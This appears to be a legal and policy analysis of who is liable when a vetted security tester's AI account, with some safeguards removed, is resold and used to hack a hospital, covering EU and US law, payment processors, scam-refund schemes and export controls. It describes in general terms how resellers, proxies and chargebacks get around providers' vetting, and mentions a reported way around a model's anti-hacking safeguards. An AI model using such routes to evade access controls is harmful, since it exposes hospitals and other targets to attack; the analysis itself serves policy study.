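The European Union's Digital Services Act has its own safe harbour for online services. A company that stores information for its users isn't liable for it if the company doesn't know that it is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. This probably covers files that a buyer uploads. It is much less clear whether the safe harbour covers code the model generates, because it is for information that a user provided. Even without the safe harbour, the provider would be liable only if the hospital had a claim under some other law.

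The Act also requires some platforms to check identities. Under Article 30, an online marketplace must collect a trader's name, contact details, payment account and a copy of an identity document or its electronic equivalent before letting the trader sell to consumers in the EU. The marketplace must make its best efforts to confirm that the information is reliable and complete, and suspend a trader who doesn't correct errors. This rule would cover a merchant selling Claude accounts as a business on a large marketplace, but probably not one advertising in a private chat group. Small marketplaces are mostly exempt.

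Article 30 could help the hospital find the reseller, but it doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to identify the people who use their models. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Users of the platform can seek compensation for losses that a breach causes, but the hospital wasn't a user in this sale.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would give some victims a stronger claim. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A model released before then would ordinarily come under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under that directive.

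Under the new directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the provider's liability to the victim isn't reduced because of the third party. So a provider couldn't tell an injured patient to collect most of the money from the hacker. It could demand a contribution from the hacker or the tester afterwards, if national law allowed, but that would be worth little if neither could pay. It also can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes the patient.

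The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A model that helps a vetted tester find weaknesses is working as intended, so the patient's lawyers would have to argue that the defect was how easily other people could get access to that capability. A court can presume a defect, however, if the provider refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules.

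Only individuals can claim under this directive, so the hospital can't. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. To recover its $2 million business loss, the hospital would have to sue under national law and usually prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

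### Does checking identity raise or lower the risk?

A provider's lawyers might worry that the more it checks its customers, the more a court will expect of it.

The social networks' defence in *Twitter v. Taamneh* relied partly on their arm's-length relationship with all their users. A provider that has read an applicant's documents, approved her and switched off some safeguards for her has given up part of that defence. The vetting also helps victims show that the provider foresaw the danger.

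Under the *Restatement*, someone who undertakes a task that protects third parties can also be liable for doing it carelessly. This shouldn't matter much for an ordinary account, because the hospital never relied on the check and a careless check is hardly worse for it than no check. But with trusted access, the provider loosened the safeguards because it relied on the vetting, so bad vetting could leave the hospital in more danger than if the programme hadn't existed.

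A provider that vouches for its users to outsiders would face a greater risk of liability. If it labelled its members' network traffic as coming from approved testers, and a hospital's firewall let the traffic through because of that label, the hospital would have relied on the provider's assurance. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to give outsiders any such assurance.

However, checking customers is a large part of taking care. In *Cox*, the majority counted the company's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had discouraged infringement, although the record companies thought them feeble. Checks also help a victim find at least one responsible person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law needs to tie every AI's action to a human before it can hold anyone accountable, and they compare this to the identity rules for banks. In the hospital case,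 that link would lead to the tester, and perhaps through her to the reseller.

American bank cases also suggest that identity checks don't automatically create a duty to strangers. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, but courts have often refused to let fraud victims who weren't customers sue a bank for careless checks. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia* (2002), for example, an appeals court held that a bank owed no duty of care to a man who had lost money to a fraudster with an account there. Similarly, Article 30 makes traders responsible for the accuracy of what they tell a marketplace, so a marketplace that collects a trader's passport isn't guaranteeing that the trader is honest.

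The two sides are partly talking about different things. Checks make it more likely that a court will find a duty of care, and less likely that it will find that the provider was careless. Here are some invented numbers for a $2 million claim, assuming that the hospital can prove everything else:

| Provider | Chance that a court finds a duty | Chance that it finds carelessness, if there is a duty | Chance of liability | Expected cost |
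|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doesn't check identity | 10% | 60% | 6% | $120,000 |
| Checks identity and watches the account | 30% | 20% | 6% | $120,000 |
| Checks identity and then ignores the account | 30% | 60% | 18% | $360,000 |

With these numbers, careful checking doesn't add to the provider's liability, and the most exposed company is one that collects passports and ignores what happens next. That seems fair. But a provider deciding whether to introduce checks doesn't know the real numbers, and it may expect a jury that has just heard about a crippled hospital to treat any missed warning sign as carelessness. If so, it will fear ending up in the bottom row however hard it tries, and might prefer to check less or keep fewer records.

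### A safe harbour for set precautions

Congress has already dealt with the fear that checking for misuse makes a company more liable. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because it screened its message boards for offensive material. Four years earlier another court had ruled in favour of CompuServe, which didn't review what its users posted. Companies could conclude that it was safer not to look. Congress passed Section 230 partly in response, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, under which a company doesn't lose its safe harbour merely because it voluntarily and diligently looks for illegal content.

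Those rules mean that looking doesn't count against a company, but they don't require it to look. A safe harbour for AI providers could ask for more by protecting them from negligence claims over a resold account only if they had taken a set of precautions, for example:

- checking the holder's identity before unlocking restricted capabilities
- checking again when somebody else seems to be using the account
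- suspending the extra capabilities within a fixed time of a credible report
- keeping records long enough for a victim to trace an attack.

The first precaution alone shouldn't be enough, since the tester would pass an identity check honestly. A provider that took all four precautions wouldn't have to persuade a jury that its checks were reasonable. If that cut the chance of being found careless from 20% to 2%, the expected cost in the table's middle row would fall from $120,000 to $12,000. The provider would then have a reason to keep records, because it would need them to prove it had complied. The provider should lose this protection if its staff actually knew about the buyer's plan.

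American copyright law has a safe harbour of this type, which protects internet providers that adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Failing to qualify doesn't count against a provider's other defences. Cox failed to qualify but still won. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, said the safe harbour only creates defences and doesn't imply that providers outside it are liable. Sotomayor objected that the ruling made the safe harbour obsolete, because a provider that faces no liability has no reason to meet its conditions.

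An AI safe harbour could have the same problem. If courts decide that providers owe no duty to victims like the hospital, few providers will take expensive precautions to earn protection they don't need. A legislature would first have to create a duty, or at least leave providers at realistic risk of being sued. Some US senators from both parties want to go further and make AI companies liable, even criminally, for the misuse of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

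The main drawback would be for victims. If the provider had taken every listed precaution and the tester had still fooled it, the hospital would lose its claim against the only party that could pay. Set precautions also go out of date, and a provider might keep following the list after sellers had learned to get around it. A regulator could update the list, or the law could treat compliance as strong evidence of care, which a victim could rebut by proving that the provider had ignored an obvious resale. The second option would protect providers less, but it would give them a reason to keep watching the account after taking the listed precautions.

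## Payment intermediaries and schemes for sharing losses

Banks and card networks, like the provider, could pay the hospital $2 million, and one of them handled the buyer's payment for the tester's login. But they know very little about the purchase, and US courts have mostly refused to hold payment companies responsible for what merchants sell. Several countries, though, have started making banks repay some scam victims, and in Britain the victim doesn't have to show that the bank did anything wrong.

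### Three payments that look ordinary

A resale usually involves three payments, and a different company may handle each one.

| Payment | Common methods | What the payment company sees | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer to reseller | Card, WeChat, Alipay, cryptocurrency | A merchant's name, the amount and a broad category such as software | Whether the provider allowed the sale |
| Reseller to account holder | Bank transfer, wallet, cash | A small sum going to an individual | That the money bought a login |
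| Holder or reseller to provider | Card | A subscription or a bill for tokens | Who uses the account |

Buying a resold login looks like any other software purchase. Even a low price is a weak clue, because many shops lawfully resell software licences at a discount.

A larger company can also hide individual sellers. Paddle, a British firm, sells software on behalf of many small vendors. According to *FTC Settles with Paddle for $5 Million*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Paddle allegedly combined the vendors' payments under its own merchant account, which made it harder for banks to watch for fraud. An API proxy hides its buyers from an AI provider in much the same way.

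In China, buyers usually pay proxies in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, according to Qian, while "card merchants" arrange the foreign billing that Anthropic requires. Visa might therefore handle only the last payment, in which a customer appears to be paying Anthropic for Claude. Other sellers avoid banks by taking cryptocurrency. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that Poison Claude, a service Okta investigated, accepts bitcoin, ethereum, litecoin and two digital currencies pegged to the dollar. These transfers appear on public ledgers, which show wallet addresses but not who owns them or what was bought.

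The payment to the provider is the most revealing of the three. If one card pays for 50 accounts in 50 people's names, the provider can see that something is wrong, and shared payment methods helped Anthropic uncover the distillation networks. Some resellers also recover their costs through chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) lists these "chargeback attacks" among the ways resellers get cheap access. Repeated disputes leave a record with both the bank and the provider. The tester pays for her own subscription with her own card, so she leaves no such record.

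### How card networks check merchants

Most merchants can't connect to Visa or Mastercard directly, so they sign up with a payment processor, which has a bank's approval to give them access. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) describes what the card networks require in return. Before accepting a merchant, the processor must find out who it is, where it is and what it sells, and check it against a list of merchants that the networks have already excluded. It must then keep watching for signs of misconduct, including a high chargeback rate, which is the share of payments that customers dispute as fraudulent. If the warning signs are bad enough, the processor must drop the merchant and report why.

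These checks are good at catching merchants who cheat their customers, because cheated customers complain, but they may miss a reseller whose logins work. Even a buyer who loses his account after a week may not want to tell his bank that he was buying forbidden access.

Criminals can also get around merchant checks by buying a payment account that has already passed an identity check. FinTech Global reports that researchers at the security company Resistant AI found about 3,000 offers for such accounts on 100 websites. They bought one, and it worked even though the company named in the documents didn't exist. Some sellers add a merchant profile and a fake website. A reseller of AI accounts could therefore take card payments through an account that somebody else had verified.

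### Are card companies liable for what merchants sell?

The main US precedent is a lawsuit over stolen photographs. Perfect 10, a magazine and website that published pictures of models, repeatedly told Visa and Mastercard that particular websites were selling its images. The card companies kept processing those websites' payments, and Perfect 10 sued them.

In *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for the card companies. The majority accepted that card payments made piracy more profitable, but reasoned that the websites could have copied and displayed the pictures without them, for instance by relying on advertising revenue. It contrasted the card companies with a search engine, which helps people find the pirated images. Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, arguing that payment was an essential step in the infringement.

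Under the majority's reasoning, the card company's link to the hospital attack is even weaker. The buyer could have paid the reseller in bitcoin, and the attack needed no payment. The hospital could answer that the tester wouldn't have sold her login for nothing, but that shows only that some payment was necessary. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision has since made this kind of copyright claim harder by requiring intent.

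The most serious recent challenge to a card network is *Fleites v. MindGeek*. Serena Fleites and other women say that Pornhub and its parent company, MindGeek, made money from videos of their sexual abuse as children, and that Visa conspired to share the profits. Federal trafficking law lets victims sue people who conspire to benefit from trafficking. In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney refused to dismiss the case against Visa.

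A second judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed it in September 2025. According to Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), he accepted that Visa plausibly knew about serious misconduct on MindGeek's sites. But conspiracy also requires an agreement to take part and an intent to further the crime, and Visa had apparently given MindGeek only its usual payment services.

The women added new allegations, and on July 9, 2026 Hsu let the federal conspiracy claim continue. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, they say Visa agreed to help make illegal content on the sites less visible. Hsu wrote that Visa had given "business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny". Payments Dive reports that he also kept a claim under California's unfair-competition law but permanently dismissed a separate civil-conspiracy claim. Nobody has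 proved the allegations, and Visa strongly disagreed with the 2022 ruling.

Eleven days later, Hsu dismissed the case against a group of hedge-fund lenders that had financed MindGeek. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) says that the women hadn't identified any specific report or message that would have told the lenders about the alleged conspiracy. The lenders also had no relationship with the people who uploaded the videos.

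These rulings suggest that a processor would not be liable for only handling payments for a shop that turned out to sell AI logins. It would be much more likely to be liable if its staff had told the shop to call itself a cloud-storage company to avoid questions from the card network. Even then, the hospital would need a different legal basis for its claim, since the trafficking law wouldn't apply.

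### The telemarketing rule and the Nuvei case

US regulators have had more success against payment companies than private victims have. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has a telemarketing rule against "assisting and facilitating" fraud. A person or company breaks it by giving a deceptive telemarketer substantial help while knowing about the deception or consciously avoiding knowledge of it. In *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Chapman* (2013), a Tenth Circuit case, the trial court had applied the rule to a woman who helped companies sell bogus promises of grants.

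In the latest case against a processor, from September 2026, the FTC accused Nuvei, a Canadian company, of processing more than $30 million in payments between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, an offshore scheme that deceived people into buying technical support. Ferguson and Meador, who run the FTC, say that Nuvei's reviewers had called the scheme "very bad" and that the company kept the business because it was profitable. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million, about 16% of what it had processed for Reimage. It must also screen its merchants more strictly and can't help them avoid fraud monitoring.

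The FTC said for the first time that when it brings a case against a payment processor under its general law against unfair practices, it must prove that the processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing about a merchant's wrongdoing. But the FTC will treat a processor as knowing whatever it would have learned from the checks that card networks require. A processor therefore can't defend itself by skipping those checks, and a low chargeback rate doesn't prove that it was unaware of the wrongdoing.

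If courts accept this approach, it could affect AI resellers. A competent reviewer should ask where a website offering Claude at 90% off gets its access. But the telemarketing rule doesn't cover a hacking attack, and the FTC's general law protects consumers from injury. The FTC could more easily pursue a processor that knowingly served a proxy selling a cheap model under an expensive model's name. That would help the proxy's customers, but the hospital would probably get nothing.

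### What happens when the payments stop

Cutting off payments can work quickly. In 2011, computer scientists led by Kirill Levchenko reported that they had bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the goods. A follow-up study found that when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks, merchants lost their accounts and some struggled to replace them.

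In a more prominent example, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after a *New York Times* column about abuse videos on the site. Within days, Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified users. The card companies' decision was not the only cause, since Pornhub had already announced some changes and was facing political pressure. Visa and Mastercard suspended MindGeek's advertising business in August 2022. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Visa announced its decision six days after Carney's ruling.

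Other merchants find another processor. Reimage also sold through Paddle, which agreed in 2025 to pay $5 million over its alleged role in the scheme. Some processors have returned to serving fraudsters. In May 2026 a court ordered one to pay $6.5 million for violating a 2015 FTC order, according to National Law Review's *Court Holds Payment Processor in Contempt for Violating FTC Order* (2026).

An AI provider could make similar test purchases by having its staff buy access from a reseller by card, send an unusual prompt and look for that prompt in the company's own logs. The provider would learn which account the reseller was using and which bank was taking the money. Acting on this information should hurt English-language resellers who depend on card payments, at least for a while. It would do little to those who take cryptocurrency, and a provider would need help from Chinese companies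 to stop payments through WeChat and Alipay.

### Singapore: the bank, then the phone company, then the customer

Schemes for repaying scam victims instead address who should bear a loss when the fraudster has gone. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, covers phishing scams in which someone impersonates a real organisation to get a victim's login details and uses them to take money from the victim's account.

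IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a guide from Singapore's telecoms regulator, describes the three steps:

1. The bank comes first because it looks after the money. If it broke one of its listed duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments, it is expected to pay.
2. If the bank followed its rules, the phone company is next. It is expected to pay if it broke a duty, such as filtering scam text messages.
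3. If both followed their rules, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

According to Tham (2024), banks must block or hold suspicious transfers of more than S$25,000 for 24 hours if over half of a balance of at least S$50,000 is leaving within a day. Suppose a scammer moves S$40,000 out of a customer's S$60,000 balance in a day. If the bank released the money immediately, it should bear the loss. If it held the money and the customer approved the transfer the next day, the loss would move down the list.

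Charltons Quantum notes that some firms objected to making the bank liable first and asked for shared responsibility or a cap on liability. But that order is simple for victims, who don't have to work out which company was more careless.

Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The country's loss-sharing framework probably explains only a small part of the fall. It generally doesn't cover transfers that victims make themselves, which accounted for 80.8% of the 16,821 cases. That leaves at most about 3,200 cases it could cover, and some of those weren't phishing. The police also credit many other measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta. There seem to be no published figures on how much banks and phone companies have paid out under the framework.

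### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain covers the transfers that Singapore leaves out. Since October 7, 2024, a person tricked by a fraudster into sending a domestic bank transfer can usually get the money back from their own bank, normally within five working days. The bank then recovers half from the firm that received the money. If a victim loses £10,000 and the bank withholds the maximum of £100, each firm pays £4,950.

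The receiving firm pays, even if its checks were good, because it gave the fraudster or his money mule an account. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and banks can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back £112 million in the rule's first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases of this kind fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%. Half a year is too short to judge whether having to reimburse victims makes banks better at stopping scams, and the UK Finance figures include losses outside the rule.

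Australia passed a broader law in February 2025, aimed first at banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. Once the government designates an industry, its companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of more than A$50 million for serious failures. Victims don't get automatic refunds, but they can claim compensation from a company that broke its duties, and a single complaints body can consider complaints against several companies at once. Australians' reported scam losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before the law passed, so any later improvement will be hard to attribute to it.

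The EU's new payment regulation, on which negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, combines these approaches. A payment company must cover losses if it lacked the required fraud protections. It must also refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the company, provided that they report it to the police. The company can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The regulation has a long transition period, so there are no results yet.

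When every company has followed the rules, a scam victim in Singapore or Australia generally bears the whole loss, while a British victim gets nearly all of it back.

### Would this work for the hospital?

Scam-repayment schemes rely on the payment and the loss being the same. A victim who sends £10,000 to a fraudster has lost £10,000, and two banks have a record of it. In the hospital case, the attacker paid $300 and the hospital lost $2 million. The hospital neither sent nor received the payment, and refunding it would return the $300 to the attacker.

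Making the payment company cover the actual loss would be far out of proportion to its role. A processor that kept 2% of the sale made $6, and would need the fees from more than 333,000 similar sales to pay for one attack on a hospital. Britain's £85,000 cap would keep the bill manageable, but it is less than 6% of this hospital's loss, and most hospitals would be too large to qualify.

The hospital also has nowhere to complain. A scam victim can call their own bank, but the hospital has no contract with the AI provider or the reseller's bank, and it may not know for months which companies were involved.

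The schemes fit another group of victims much better: customers whose AI accounts thieves have taken over. The software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he hadn't authorised was in nearly the same position as a phishing victim in Singapore. He was the provider's customer, and the provider knew exactly how much the thief had spent. A rule could require the provider to send an alert when spending jumps, let customers freeze their accounts, and hold unusual use until the customer approves it. A provider that skipped one of these steps would have to cancel the bill. But the provider would need a way to spot customers who sold their access and then falsely reported a theft.

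Singapore's scheme is useful for the hospital's case because it lists duties that an outsider can check. The AI provider would take the bank's place because it controls the access, and payment companies would be next in line to cover losses, as phone companies are in Singapore. Someone would still have to investigate the attack and estimate the loss, which is far harder than reading a bank statement. If the provider and the payment company had followed every rule, the hospital would recover nothing from either.

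Britain's rule that the receiving firm pays half, whatever its conduct, would help the hospital more. The AI provider hosted the account used in the attack, much as a bank hosts a money mule's account. But a bank's liability under that rule can't exceed the money that passed through it, whereas the provider could owe millions over a $20 subscription.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

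The usual objection to such duties is that banks and processors will protect themselves by dropping anyone who looks risky. The judges in *Perfect 10* warned in 2007 that if card companies became liable for what merchants sold, they might stop financing legally risky purchases, and a dishonest company could get a competitor cut off by sending false complaints.

Perfect 10 had lost its card-processing account in 2001 because, the processor said, too many of its customers were disputing charges. Perfect 10 claimed that hackers had caused the disputes, that the dispute rate dropped once the hacking stopped, and that the processor put it on an industry blacklist anyway. An honest AI company hit by a wave of stolen-card purchases could end up in the same position.

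Riverfront Times expects the Visa case to make processors warier of adult performers, including those whose work is legal. It says performers already face closed accounts and higher fees, and that small creators without lawyers would suffer most. Small companies that lawfully resell AI access would have similar reason to worry, because a processor that can't tell authorised resellers from unauthorised ones may find it cheaper to refuse both.

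British banks closed more than 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures from the country's financial regulator reported in 2023. These closures came before the repayment rule, and many of them probably did stop criminals. The figures don't show how many honest customers lost their accounts, which is the number that matters for this objection.

The FTC has rejected strict liability for payment processors. Ferguson and Meador argue that some bad merchants will get past even a careful processor, so if processors were liable for every such failure, they would serve only well-established businesses. Their knowledge standard should make a processor less nervous about accepting a new AI company, but some fear will remain because "should have known" leaves room for argument after something has gone wrong.

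Delaying payments does less damage than closing accounts. Singapore's finance regulator accepts that its 24-hour holds inconvenience honest people, and Gan (2026), in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, says that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag are legitimate. Those customers can still complete their payments the next day. A card processor could similarly hold a suspicious AI reseller's money while it asks the AI provider whether the reseller is authorised. Providers would have to answer promptly, and a public list of authorised resellers would save them most of the work.

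## What frontier AI rules require of each party

Card networks require processors to check their merchants, but AI providers mostly check their customers by choice. No AI-specific law in force in the United States or the European Union seems to require a provider to identify the people who use its models. Most new rules on advanced AI apply to the company that builds the model and hardly mention anyone who sells or shares access to it. Export controls are the main exception, and the US government tightened them twice in 2026.

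China's regulations on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, require services that generate text, images or video to confirm a user's identity before letting the user publish anything. A phone number can be enough, but it is weak evidence of identity because China has a large trade in other people's SIM cards.

### Know-your-customer rules for AI

In May 2023 Microsoft borrowed the phrase "know your customer" from banking. It proposed that companies running powerful AI should know which cloud the AI ran on, which customers had access to it and what content it produced. That October, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower version, in which companies that rent out computing power would identify any customer renting enough to train an advanced model. They argued that this would also close a gap in chip export controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't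 buy restricted chips could still rent them.

President Biden took up the idea the same month in an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the rule also drew on a 2021 order by President Trump about hackers renting American servers. It would have required US cloud companies to find out whether an account's ultimate owners were foreign and to verify the identity of any who were. The companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help hackers.

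Foreign resellers would have needed their own identification programmes. The US company would have had to enforce them, possibly by dropping a reseller that didn't comply, because the proposal gave the government no direct way to act against the reseller. Once a year, the company and its resellers would have certified their programmes and reported how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Civil penalties would have reached $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful offender could have faced 20 years in prison.

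This proposal set unusually detailed duties for resellers, but it would have missed most of the trade in AI accounts. It defined a foreign reseller as one with a formal business relationship with the US company, which an unauthorised API proxy doesn't have. It also covered services on which customers can run software they choose, a description that fits a rented server much better than a Claude subscription. The record of IP addresses would still have been useful because it covers activity after sign-up.

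Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own 2021 order could still support a similar rule.

California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

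Apart from Microsoft's, these proposals mainly dealt with customers who might train a dangerous model, but the buyer in the hospital case only needed to log in to one that had already been trained.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, for intentional or negligent violations.

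The Act doesn't require providers to vet users, but the accompanying code of practice mentions vetting in its examples of safety measures. One example is releasing a model in stages, for instance by first limiting API access to vetted users and then widening it as the company learns how people use the model. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused.

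A company that signs the code can choose other measures, and the code has no specific rule against vetted users passing on their access. But the measures it chooses must withstand attempts to get around them. The Commission could reasonably argue that a vetting scheme fails this test if a member can defeat it by mailing a security key to a stranger.

Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to property. If the hospital were in France and a patient died because of the attack, the provider would normally have ten days from when it learned that its model was involved. Its report would have to describe the chain of events, which ought to reveal the resale. But the provider might never learn of its model's role, since the attacker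 used the tester's account and the hospital may not know which model he used.

The Act requires little of the other parties. A reseller who supplies an AI system in the EU may count as a "distributor", but distributors' duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The tester is probably a "deployer", because she uses the system for work, but her duties as a deployer concern how she uses it and don't stop her from selling a login. The Act places no duties on payment companies as such.

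### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

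The attack on the hospital, which lost $2 million, would fall far below the law's threshold. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack also counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the buyer directed himself wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can trigger a report if people are hurt, but someone who buys a login gets only the model's answers, not its weights.

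SB 53 could still turn a provider's voluntary vetting into a legal duty, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If OpenAI promised in its framework to give a dangerous capability only to verified users and then broke that promise, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if nobody was harmed. The risk of a penalty encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to promise as little as possible.

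New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The department also supervises New York banks and their identity checks, so it should have experience with accounts that change hands. However, the act doesn't require AI developers to identify their customers.

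### The Fable 5 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict specific AI models, apparently for the first time. They were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for selected users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, including people living in the US and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

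The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the method had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned on July 1.

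Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was a response to the directive. If a similar order came, Anthropic might be able to block foreign nationals and keep serving Americans.

Resale would quickly weaken such a block. A foreign buyer would need an American's account, so Americans could charge more for theirs. The provider could then be liable too. US regulators can generally impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew about it, though they take the company's precautions into account. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, with a maximum prison sentence of 20 years.

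The account holder might also have broken export rules. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that Anthropic's business customers may have to keep foreign staff from using a controlled model, including through internal tools or automated agents. The consultant who lends her login to a teammate for free could be breaking export law if the model is controlled and the teammate is Canadian, even though a law modelled on money-mule offences would pose little risk to her.

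It isn't clear that the directive was lawful. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud isn't subject to export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that the department had said letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export if they couldn't download it or receive its code. Claude's users never download the model. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive in June, but the government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the court may never decide whether the directive was lawful.

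The directive was not based on a general licensing rule. An executive order of June 2 invites developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement.

### Renting chips from abroad

The Commerce Department's other big change of 2026 deals with the gap that Egan and Heim pointed out. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, in force since November 19, to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting chips abroad.

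A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of a chip's power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading these customers across several connected sites.

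Data-centre operators must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They must find out who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, so a Singapore shell company with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so operators must consider their customers' customers.

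Suppose a data centre in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud company, which rents 800 of them to a firm in Shanghai. Those 800 chips come to about 12.7 million units, so a data centre operator who knows about the second deal needs a licence. This is true even if the Malaysian company found the Shanghai customer a year after signing, because the rule covers later changes in use. Deliberately ignoring warning signs counts as knowledge, and export rules already forbid chip sellers from doing it.

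This is the closest any US rule comes to making a company look beyond the customer it signed up, but it does not readily apply to the resale of AI accounts. An individual developer in Shanghai isn't a company, and a single resold Claude login uses a tiny fraction of 760 chips. The rule also covers computing power, and selling a model's answers may not count as supplying computing power.

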